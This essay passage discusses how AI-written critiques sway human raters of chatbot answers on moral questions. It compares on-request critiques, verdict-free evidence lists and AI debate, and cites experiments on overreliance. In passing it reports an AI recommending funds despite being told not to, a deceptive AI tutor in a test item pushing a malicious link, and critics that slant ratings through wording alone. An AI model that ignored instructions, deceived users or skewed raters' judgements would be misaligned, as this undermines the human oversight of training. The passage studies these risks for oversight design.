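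Raters can also produce a reason easily by paraphrasing the critique. When OpenAI's raters copied AI critiques of summaries into their own lists, they left most of them unedited. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people follow moral advice first and justify it afterwards, so even a sincere reason may not explain why a rater changed the rating. A stricter rule could require the reason to refer to something in the item, accepting "The user says she has seen proof, so this isn't gossip" but rejecting "the critique makes a good point". Someone would have to apply that rule consistently, and it would favour raters who write well.

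The safest choice is to save both ratings and choose between them according to use. First ratings suit answer keys for testing models and research on how much people disagree. For training, a company could use the final rating when a reviewer confirms that the critique exposed a factual error in the answer. If the rating changed because the rater gave a different weight to the friend's interest in knowing, the company could keep the first rating, or train on the spread of first ratings instead of a single average.

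Saving the ratings from both before and after the critique also lets the company monitor the critic. If one critique moves nearly every rater towards the same number, someone can check whether it makes a decisive point or is just persuasively worded.

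## Showing the critique only on request

If critiques stay hidden until a rater asks for them and he opens only some, the ones he doesn't read can't influence his ratings. Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment included a button for requesting the AI's advice among its forcing designs, but no published experiment seems to have compared showing critiques on request with showing them automatically during moral rating. Research on other tasks suggests that people often press the button almost every time, and that they may follow advice more closely when they have asked for it.

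### Versions of the button

The simplest version is a "Show critique" button that reveals the whole text at once, including the suggested 3.

A staged version reveals the critique in steps. The first click might show only a topic ("someone who isn't in the conversation"), the second a consideration ("the friend's interest in knowing"), and the third the full text with its verdict. A rater who needed only a nudge can stop after the first click and think the rest through himself. The interface also logs how much of the critique he had opened when he chose his rating. But a rater in a hurry may click through all three steps without pausing.

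A company could also limit requests to, say, 10 in a batch of 50 items. Raters would probably save them for the hardest items, where Tamura and colleagues' results suggest an argument is most likely to reverse someone's judgement. A limit would therefore reduce the number of critiques people read but concentrate their influence on the hardest items.

In the last version, the button appears only after the rater has locked a first rating. The company then knows what every rater thought before seeing the critique, including those who never ask for it. This version is also easy to combine with the others.

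### Advice that people have asked for

Most laboratory studies of advice give it to participants whether they want it or not, as Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) note in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. Research on workplaces and everyday conversations offers more evidence on how people respond to requested and unrequested advice. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Tainted suggestions* (2021) summarises a study of nearly 900 workers, who trusted advice far more when they had asked for it. They tended to suspect that unrequested advice served the adviser's own interests, even if the adviser was a friend. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* likewise found that people considered unsolicited advice less useful and were less likely to act on it.

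This may not fully apply to an AI critic, because a critique that appears automatically on every item doesn't look self-serving in the same way. Raters might even follow a critique they didn't request more closely if they take it as a hint about the rating the company wants.

Moral questions give people a further reason to ask for the critique. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) points out that taking advice can make someone facing an ethical dilemma feel that the adviser shares responsibility. A rater who asks because he would rather not decide alone will probably be receptive to the rating the critique suggests.

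Limits and delays also make advice harder to get, and people may give more weight to advice when they have to give something up for it. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, had 73 students estimate dates in US history and offered them other students' estimates. When the advice was free, 95% accepted it, and their average weight of advice was 0.46. When it cost $4, only 56% accepted it, but their average weight was 0.72. The students who paid might have been less sure of their own answers, so a second experiment gave everyone both free and paid advice without a choice. The average weight was 0.42 for free advice and 0.62 for paid advice.

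These figures need independent support. The Many Co-Authors project, which collects information on where the data in Gino's papers came from, began after allegations, which Gino denies, of falsified data in several other papers. Its page on this paper, *Living #136*, has no statement from the author. Kämmer and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by other researchers in which people also gave more weight to paid advice. But that advice came from experts, so people may have taken the price as a sign of quality. In Ronayne and Sgroi's *Ignoring Good Advice* (2018), 1,503 people were less likely to use a highly paid adviser, though the pay was the adviser's earnings, not a fee for asking.

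### How often people press the button

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and gave them a button that revealed an AI-written plan. People pressed it for 81% of the events, and 126 of the 200 pressed it every time. Of the plans they wrote after pressing it, 53% were near-copies of the AI's (more than 80% textual similarity). In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive the AI's plan or to work alone, and only 25% of the plans from people who received it were near-copies.

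Part of that gap could arise because people who ask are the ones most inclined to copy. But this can't explain all of it if the two groups were otherwise alike. Even if everyone who would copy an assigned plan was among those who asked, the rate among askers would be 25/81, or about 31%, well short of 53%. Across all events in the first experiment, about 43% of plans were near-copies made on request. The button was therefore associated with more copying overall, even though fewer people saw the AI's plan.

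The experiments differed in other ways too. For example, people in the second one planned their first event without help, which may have got them used to doing the work themselves. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about on-request designs, but it doesn't establish that asking for help causes people to copy it.

Colombatto and colleagues had also removed an important step from each AI plan in the first experiment. People who declined the AI's help included that step in 30% of their plans, compared with 15% for people who asked for help. In the second experiment, the researchers removed three steps from each plan, and people who worked alone included 25% of them, compared with 18% for those who received the AI's plan. This time the help was assigned at random, so the AI's plan probably caused people to overlook the missing steps. A critique that raises only the friend's interest in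 knowing could similarly make a rater less likely to ask whether she would want to be told.

### When "I don't know" disappears

Some rating forms let people answer "unsure". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on a similar option, with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong.

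In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. A repeat with prepared AI answers gave 44% and 3%. Later experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Two of these experiments were identical except that in one the AI's answer appeared on request and in the other it appeared automatically:

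| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Having to request advice made little difference to how often people answered "I don't know", probably because most of them did request it. In the on-request experiment, they asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, or 4.53 when money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the drop in "I don't know" answers to merely having access to AI, but people requested advice so often that the drop may come mostly from seeing an answer.

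People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's answers also replaced some correct ones. In an experiment that measured confidence without money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't be sensible delegation, because it was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and someone who believes an AI is usually right has a reason to use its answer.

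Moral uncertainty is different from not knowing the colour of a uniform. A rater may be unsure about the affair answer because the user didn't mention whether her friend would want to know, and a critic that reads the same message can't supply that information. Or he may see strong reasons on both sides, so "unsure" accurately describes his view. In either case, a critique that gives him one well-stated reason may make a definite score feel justified without resolving his uncertainty. The film experiments gave people answers rather than critiques, so the extent to which critiques have this effect is unknown.

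A company that wants to record uncertainty should offer "unsure" both before and after the critique is available, and save both responses. If 30 of 100 raters choose it at first and only 4 do so after reading the critique, the company shouldn't treat the drop as evidence that the critique made the question clearer. Separate options for "I'd need to know more" and "I see strong reasons on both sides" would be more informative than a single "unsure". Without such options, some raters will probably choose 5, and the company won't be able to tell their doubt from a considered middle rating.

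Asking for a confidence score may also discourage people from choosing "unsure". In the one film experiment that asked for confidence, people with no AI and no money at stake declined to answer only 17% of the time, about half as often as in the other film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing, and dropped it from later experiments.

### Choosing an AI moral advisor, or none

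A request button could also let raters choose between critics. In Park and colleagues' study of everyday dilemmas, participants could choose among three AI advisors. They most often chose the one that argued from their own values for the option those values seemed to oppose. The other two recommended the option participants' values seemed to favour, one arguing from those values (31% of choices) and the other from the opposing value (29%).

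Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative that appeals to what they care about. But the two less popular advisors, who together got 60% of the votes, made the same recommendation and may have split the people who agreed with it. The result would look almost the same if everyone picked an advisor they agreed with and 40% of participants' own decisions went against what the questionnaire implied. Participants didn't record their own decisions before choosing an advisor, so the study can't show whether they wanted to be challenged or agreed with.

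Participants had to choose one of three advisors for these dilemmas, but could refuse all three in later tasks, such as deciding how to answer a hostile comment. They refused 12% of the time when they would only consult the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The most popular advisor also lost its lead in these tasks.

People who clearly prioritised one of the competing values refused to consult an AI more often. The third of participants with the weakest priorities refused in 5% of choices about consulting, compared with 17% for the third with the strongest. If raters behave similarly, on-request critiques will mostly influence people who weigh the values more evenly. These choices were hypothetical, though, and the 12% refusal rate suggests that most people are willing to consult an AI about a moral question.

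### The raters who never ask

The rater who gave the affair answer a 7 thought it was tactful and hadn't considered the friend. He doesn't know he has missed something, so he has no reason to press the button. A rater who is already wondering about the friend is more likely to press it, though he needs the critique less. An on-request design can therefore fail the confident but mistaken raters that critics are supposed to help.

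Kämmer and colleagues found the same pattern in research on human advice, where people ask for advice more when they are uncertain and less when they are overconfident. People also ask less when they fear looking incompetent, so raters may avoid the button if they think their employer is counting requests.

In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, confident people asked for help less often but were no more likely to include the missing step. People who declined help covered 27% of the steps in a model plan, while people in the second experiment who had to work alone covered 44%. The two experiments may not be fully comparable, but there is no sign in these figures that people declined because they could manage well without help. Declining help was also associated with a later rise in self-confidence.

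Self-selection doesn't always make matters worse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that people didn't seek AI advice more on the tasks where it was more polarising. A confident moral rater may also be right. If he has thought about the friend and still prefers discretion, leaving the critique closed preserves the independent view the company is paying for. A company could automatically show corrections of plain misreadings, such as "The user says she has seen proof", and show arguments about values only on request.

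An interface could also let the AI choose when to offer a critique. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every financial decision with one that advised on only some. Self-described experts accepted more of the advice they received from the selective AI, while other people tended to accept less. The experts also grew less receptive over time when advice came with every decision, and selective advice reduced this decline. The researchers chose at random when the AI gave no advice and kept the quality of its advice the same, so better advice can't explain the difference. However, all the advice was appropriate, and a flawed critique might also gain influence by being rare.

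### What a comparison must report

Suppose that 1,000 raters score the affair answer under each design, and that "following" a critique means moving towards the rating it supports. These figures are invented:

| | Shown to everyone | Shown on request |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who see the critique | 1,000 | 300 |
| Raters who follow it | 400 | 180 |
| Share of viewers who follow it | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all ratings affected | 40% | 18% |

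The button cuts the critique's total influence by more than half, but raters who view the critique follow it 60% of the time, up from 40% with automatic display. Either figure alone would make the button look like a clear success or a clear failure. The reduction in total influence also depends on how often raters ask for the critique. If 60% of viewers follow it, the critique affects more ratings with the button than with automatic display once more than two thirds of raters press it. People in the event-planning and film experiments asked more often than that.

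Asking may not have changed anyone's behaviour in this example. The 300 raters who opened the critique might have followed it 60% of the time even if it had appeared automatically. The other 700 would then account for the remaining 220 of the 400 followers, a rate of 31%. To find out, a company could record everyone's first rating, ask who wants the critique, and then show it to a random half of the askers and a random half of the non-askers. Comparing final ratings within each group would show how much the critique affects that group. The results for non-askers would be less certain, because people may react differently to advice they have just turned down.

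The comparison must also separate sound critiques from flawed ones. If raters see sound critiques 80% of the time and follow both kinds equally often, automatic display leads 320 raters to follow sound critiques and 80 to follow flawed ones. With the button, the numbers are 144 and 36. The button reduces overreliance, but it also reduces the help raters get from sound critiques, and they are no better at telling the two kinds apart. A fair report would therefore give the share of raters who asked for the critique and the change in ratings, both among those who saw it and among everyone, with separate figures for sound and flawed critiques. It should also count the raters who didn't ask and missed a plain error that the critique would have pointed out, because figures based only on opened critiques leave them out.

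## Showing evidence and considerations without a verdict

Critiques shown only on request still include a suggested rating. Another design shows every rater facts and considerations but no verdict, so raters have to work out the rating themselves. The best evidence for this design comes from fact-checking, where it helped inexperienced raters. Results for balanced lists of pros and cons are mixed, and no published experiment seems to have compared critiques with and without a verdict in moral rating.

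### Ten conditions for checking facts

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed test, at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate, and the researchers compared the raters' answers with the majority view of three trained fact-checkers. To help the raters, the team built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

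Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore proposed leaving confident cases to the AI and sending uncertain ones to people. Their main experiment tested whether the AI could still help people with the sentences it handled worst.

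Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, worked under different conditions. One had no help. Eight saw various combinations of the AI's search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These are the shares of correct ratings for three of the groups:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
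|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% for raters with no help, but 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

Quotes helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and a verdict together helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than they would have alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning also caused overreliance. A verdict by itself helped when the AI was right and did no statistically clear harm when it was wrong. In the footbridge experiment, however, advice without reasoning persuaded people at least as well as advice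 with reasoning.

Some raters saw the quotes and the AI's reasoning but no verdict, which is the closest match to a critique without a suggested rating. They did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and not significantly worse when it was wrong, but their overall gain was not statistically significant. Leaving out the verdict may make little difference when raters can easily guess it from the reasoning.

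Quotes may be safer because a quote can be accurate and useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. But the result is less certain than the table suggests. The p-value for the advantage over no help (p = .023) isn't corrected for the researchers' comparison of nine displays with the same baseline. Quotes also weren't significantly better overall than the display with reasoning and verdicts. A rating of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, so part of the gain may have come from people becoming more willing to answer.

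Raters who saw the two-sided display were right 64.9% of the time, which isn't significantly different from the accuracy of unassisted raters. They did about as well as unassisted raters whether the AI was right or wrong. They may have ignored the display, since it contained twice as much text as the next longest one. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. Debates in which the two sides answer each other may work differently.

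Some additional groups could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. It also didn't stop people from overrelying on the display with reasoning and verdicts, although higher pay had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. All the displays slowed raters down, and search results without selected quotes slowed them the most.

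### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. On the 280 hard sentences, unassisted raters were now right 74.1% of the time, and quotes no longer clearly helped. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unassisted raters. The fullest display now drew fairly skilled raters towards the answers of an AI that was right on about 60% of these sentences.

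Weaker raters may have left the pool in the meantime, so practice might not explain the whole improvement. Either way, a company can't test a display once on new raters and assume the result will still hold a year later. It could show a random share of items without help and check from time to time whether raters still do better with help.

That check needs an answer key, and Jain and colleagues mention moral reasoning as an area that may lack one. It's also unclear how practice affects moral raters. After scoring 5,000 answers, the rater from the affair example might have learned to look for people who aren't in the conversation, so a critique about the friend would add little. Or he might have fallen into the habit of giving tactful answers a 7 because nobody told him what he had missed, in which case he would need critiques more than he did at the start.

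### Evidence for and against

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI," in which the person chooses which options to consider and the AI supplies evidence for and against each one without recommending any. Most decision aids instead recommend one answer and then defend it.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes Miller's example of a doctor examining a patient's skin. The system rules out unlikely conditions and lists several plausible ones, such as melanoma and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). For each, it shows which signs fit and which don't, and the doctor weighs them. Miller argues that this suits how people make decisions, because they tend to start with a few possibilities and test them. A single recommendation leaves them to accept or reject it.

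Weighing evidence takes more effort, though, and Miller intends the approach for occasional decisions with fairly high stakes. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. Moral rating looks more like a decision at scale, since raters get through long batches of short items. But a company that collects moral ratings wants the raters' own views, and a faster way of getting people to agree with an AI wouldn't provide them.

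Two experiments on evaluative AI reached different conclusions. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had people classify house prices as low, medium or high. Their system used a measure called weight of evidence, usually defined as

weight of evidence = log(probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If large gardens are three times as common among expensive houses as among other houses, a large garden has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "expensive". People who saw evidence for and against each price band made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They also relied on the AI less, but they ignored it when it was right slightly more often than people who saw a recommendation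 did.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no improvement. Kornowicz gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as age, education and working hours, and asked how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income. He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

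| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but people in all three groups with evidence were significantly slower than people with no AI or only a recommendation. The last row is Kornowicz's version of evaluative AI. Only 63% of that group opened the evidence every time.

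His experiment had limited room to show a benefit, because each person made just four estimates and the AI's score (0.178) was only a little better than that of people working alone. Le and colleagues showed some evidence automatically, whereas his evaluative group had to press buttons to see it. That difference can't fully explain the results, because people who saw all the evidence automatically didn't clearly benefit either.

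When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 51% to 66% in the groups with AI. The AI seems to have replaced some of the participants' own reasoning, even when it gave no verdict. This is a bigger concern for moral rating than the extra 15 seconds.

The evidence in this experiment also partly revealed the model's verdict. Kornowicz produced the evidence with a method that divides a model's output among the facts that went into it, and displayed the shares as bars. Anyone who compared the total length of the bars on each side could tell which side the model's output favored. Moral considerations don't come with such numbers. To calculate a weight of evidence for the friend's interest in knowing, someone would have to settle the moral question first, because they would need to know how often such an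 interest is present when silence is right and when it is wrong.

### Comments on the rater's own reasons

An AI can also comment on what the rater has written instead of giving a verdict. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tried this with 21 people who managed an imaginary investor's money. In one round, participants pressed a button and got recommendations. In another, they wrote a plan with their reasons, and the AI added comments to it about points they might have overlooked.

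With recommendations, 45% of participants' trades came directly from the AI. With comments, 23% of their trades differed from the plan they had written. These figures aren't directly comparable, because people might have made some of the recommended trades anyway. More participants got new insights from the recommendations (67% against 52%), but more found the comments helpful (81% against 71%). Participants took about twice as long with comments, largely because they had to write. The portfolios ended up about equally diversified. The sample is too small for firm conclusions.

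In the affair example, the rater's reason for giving a 7 was "tactful, and it's the couple's business". The AI might add, "The user says she has seen proof. The answer doesn't discuss whether her friend would want to know." This connects the missing consideration to his own thinking. But an AI that always looks for gaps in the rater's reasoning will tend to push him away from his first rating, whatever it was, as the counterarguments seemed to do in Tamura and colleagues' study.

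The AI also has to follow its instructions. During preparations for the investment study, the AI sometimes recommended specific funds even though the researchers had told it not to. A company that tells an AI critic to leave out its verdict should check that it does.

### Arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 participants answer four hard questions each, on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone gave a first answer, questioned an AI freely and then answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for each of the two possible answers before questioning the AI. Participants knew that the AI was usually right, and its direct answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

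When the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Across all questions, the two groups scored 73% and 69%, which isn't a significant difference. Neither group did better than the 75% that someone would have scored by copying the AI's direct answers.

Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the AI in general. On average, someone who started undecided would have ended up about 83% sure of the AI's answer without the arguments and 74% sure with them. The researchers found no clear sign that the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities by the Brier score, which can happen if they are less sure of their right answers or surer of their wrong ones.

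Showing people two answers doesn't always make them cautious. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people an AI's two most likely answers to a question, with a short explanation of each. The questions included logic puzzles, reading comprehension and conversations in which an AI assistant might be acting deceptively. On 122 of the questions about which the AI was least confident, seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy from 28% to 38%. About two thirds of that gain came from questions the AI got right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points on the ones the AI got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

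After reading through the items, Xu and colleagues concluded that people tended to favour the first answer on the list and discount the second, even when the second was right, but they didn't test this by swapping the order. If they are right, a list can act as an unintended recommendation. They also found some subjective questions, such as what makes a cartoon caption funny, that most people answered correctly alone but incorrectly with the AI's suggestions. Such questions are closer to moral ones than logic puzzles are, but only 15 items of any kind showed this pattern.

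The same team also tried splitting each question into parts, about nine on average. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the answers into a final one. The team saw no sign of the same overreliance, but individual accuracy was about the same as without help (26% with it, 28% without).

When the AI split the deception items into smaller questions, it left out the deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The AI splitting the question wrote ten questions about gardening, the supposed topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. All of the final answers on deception were wrong. An AI could make the same mistake with the affair answer by asking whether gossip damages friendships and whether couples value privacy, but never whether the chatbot was right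 to advise silence.

### Written reasons, highlights and summaries

Pointing at the relevant words may be safer than explaining what they mean. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Participants worked without AI, with an AI's verdict alone, and with the verdict plus written reasons, highlighted words or both. The AI was wrong on a fifth of the items. On those, people made the same mistake this often:

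| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| No AI | 53% |
| Verdict | 71% |
| Verdict and highlights | 72% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 77% |
| Verdict, highlights and written reasons | 78% |

Written reasons significantly increased overreliance, but highlights did not. Neither improved overall accuracy, and both raised the time per item from about 6 seconds to more than 10. Every screen with AI included a verdict, so the experiment can't show how highlights would work without one.

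For the affair answer, the screen could highlight where the user says she has seen proof. The rater would go back to her message instead of reading someone else's account of it, and he would have no sentence to copy as his reason. But highlights can only mark text in the conversation, which doesn't mention the friend's interest in knowing, so the rater might never consider it.

A study in emergency medicine seems to favour giving verdicts. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Some cases came with no AI support, some with a running summary of the patient's condition, and some with the summary plus a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end. The recommendation was wrong a quarter of the time. The odds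 of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high as with no support, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, the two kinds of AI support didn't differ significantly, and the recommendations may not have caused much of the gain. Clinicians settled most of their answers before the recommendation appeared. These early answers were right 64% of the time in cases that would end with a recommendation, compared with 55% in cases with only a summary. The 64% figure leaves out wrong early answers that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation, but there were too few of these to explain the whole gap. Clinicians also did about equally well whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

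One participating surgeon said that many of these decisions are "based on values and not data" and didn't trust an AI to make them. Participants worried less about the summaries, although a surgical trainee warned that a summary could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information". A summary of a moral question can be slanted in this way even more easily.

### The affair critique as a neutral list

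The original critique argues that the chatbot neglected the friend's interest in knowing, and it suggests a 3. A version without a verdict might read:

> The user says she has seen proof of the affair, but she doesn't say whether her friend suspects anything or would want to know. The chatbot advises her to keep quiet. Some people would support this advice because the relationship is the couple's business, the friend may already know, or telling her could end the friendship. Others would oppose it because the friend may want to know, may be making decisions about her home, money or health without this information, or could later find out that the user knew.

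The rater can check the first part against the conversation, much as Jain and colleagues' raters could check a quote, so their best result is most likely to carry over to this part. He can't check the rest in the same way. He still learns about the friend's interest in knowing, which he had missed, but also that she may already know, which could be a reason to stay at 7, and nothing on the screen suggests how far to move.

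The list is longer than the critique, and a rater who is paid per item may skim it. The list may also keep the rater from thinking of anything else, as the incomplete plans did in the event-planning experiment. It omits, for example, how the partner might react to being exposed and whether the user could speak to the partner first. Ending the list with the question "Is anything missing?" might help, but only if the rater stops to answer it.

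### How a list can still imply a verdict

Whoever writes the list has to choose what goes on it. If the list above left out the possibility that the friend already knows, every remaining sentence would still be true, but the advice would look worse. Chatbots can also slant a discussion without stating a conclusion, as Teng and colleagues' did.

Wording can also sway raters. In the original critique, saying that the chatbot "neglects" the friend's interest presents the omission as a fault, and saying that she holds "a false belief" assumes she doesn't know. Even without loaded words, one side can be more vivid than the other. "She may be about to sign a mortgage with him" will probably move people more than "the couple's privacy", although each is a single consideration. The list above has this problem, because home, money and health are more concrete than anything on the supporting side.

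A company can test a list for slant before using it. It could show the list to people who haven't seen the original critique and ask them to guess what rating its writer would give. If 80 of 100 people guess a low rating, the list contains a verdict. Park and colleagues used a similar check for the opposite purpose, to confirm that readers could tell which decision each AI reply favoured.

The company could easily measure the effect of order by showing half the raters the supporting reasons first and the other half the opposing reasons first. If the two groups averaged 5.9 and 5.3, order alone would account for a difference of 0.6 points on the 1-to-9 scale. The company could also leave out one randomly chosen consideration for each rater. Comparing the ratings of people who did and didn't see the consideration about the friend's home, money and health would show how much it influences them.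 That influence may be appropriate if the consideration is a good one, but the company would know which sentences need the most careful wording.

Randomly varying the order and selection of items on the lists also gives raters different slants, which should partly cancel out when their ratings are averaged. Averaging can't remove a slant that all the raters share, so this wouldn't correct a bias in everything the AI writes, such as a general preference for openness over privacy.

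### When equal space misleads

Suppose the chatbot had advised the user to blackmail her friend's partner. A list of three reasons for and three against would suggest that sensible people are evenly split on this advice. Critics of journalism call this false balance, as when a news programme gives a fringe claim as much time as the evidence against it. To list three reasons in favour, the AI would have to make weak ones sound respectable, perhaps including that the user would benefit from the money.

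The two-sided display in Jain and colleagues' experiment shows how this can happen. It paired the AI's best output in favour of "accurate" with its best output in favour of "inaccurate". Even if 95% of the AI's runs had found a sentence accurate, a rater would have seen one output on each side and no sign of how lopsided the runs were. The experiment mostly avoided this problem because it used only sentences on which the AI was fairly unsure, but a company that used the same display on every item would often run into it.

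Even in a more disputed case, the number of reasons is a poor measure of their strength. Three small points about tact and timing don't outweigh one serious point about someone's safety, but they take up more of the screen. Cutting both sides to the same length can make the display more misleading if the serious point loses the detail that shows why it is serious.

An uneven list would be more accurate in such cases, but it also implies a verdict, because someone has to decide that the case is lopsided. The company wanted much the same judgement from its raters. Factual points are easier to handle because they don't need an opposing view. If the chatbot had called the affair a rumour, the screen could show that the user says she has seen proof.

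For questions of value, a company could use ratings from people who haven't seen any AI input to decide how much space to give each side. If 96 of 100 unassisted raters score the blackmail advice below 5, the company doesn't need to invent three reasons in its favour. If they split 60 to 40 on the affair answer, equal space is reasonable. The company might also skip the list whenever unassisted raters nearly all agree, since they don't seem to need help, but people can also agree because they have all overlooked the same thing. If 96 of 100 raters had liked the chatbot's discretion because none of them had thought of the friend, the company would withhold the list on the item where it could help most.

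## Showing two AI systems arguing opposite sides

In a debate, each AI system criticizes the other's case before the person decides. A list of considerations includes no such rebuttals, so a rater may give a weak reason for keeping quiet about an affair as much weight as a strong one. In experiments on factual claims, people who saw debates gave up right answers less often than people who heard one AI argue for one side. There seem to be no published experiments in which people judged AI debates about moral questions, where it is less clear what a debate is meant to establish.

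### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the format as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions that are too hard to judge unaided. For the affair answer, a debate could go like this:

1. The rater reads the user's question and the chatbot's answer.
2. One AI system has to argue that the advice was right, and another that it was wrong.
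3. Each makes an opening statement.
4. Each replies to the other for a fixed number of rounds, and the rater may put questions to either side.
5. The rater gives a rating.

The AI arguing against the advice might start by saying that the friend has an interest in knowing about the affair. The other AI could reply that the user never said her friend was unaware of it. The first could answer that the chatbot didn't know whether the friend was aware, and should have asked before recommending silence. A static list could include all three points, but it wouldn't show that the second weakens the first or that the third answers the second.

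The systems can take turns or write at the same time. If they take turns, the second can respond to what the first has just argued, and also goes last. Writing at the same time removes that advantage, because each system has access only to the earlier rounds. One statement still has to come first on the screen, so researchers often show half the judges the opposite order.

In the original proposal, the two systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments assign the sides instead, so in a one-sided case, such as the chatbot advising blackmail, one AI might have to defend the advice. If both systems were free to choose, they could both condemn it, and the rater would see that there was nothing to dispute.

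Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the person can question it. An ordinary critique resembles consultancy because one AI argues for one side. Tamura and colleagues' participants in effect faced a consultant that always disagreed with them, and about a third changed sides.

### Why the truth might win

Irving and colleagues' central hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer has to fit everything the judge can check, so the opponent can refute it by finding one place where it doesn't. The judge only has to recognise the fault once the opponent has pointed it out.

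In one example from Irving and colleagues, one AI states how many primes there are below a million, and another disputes the number. The first AI must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and the second AI picks that half. They keep halving, and after about 20 steps they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without doing the full count. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters and a judge who gets simple steps right, debate can in theory settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of these problems seem far too hard for the judge to solve or check alone.

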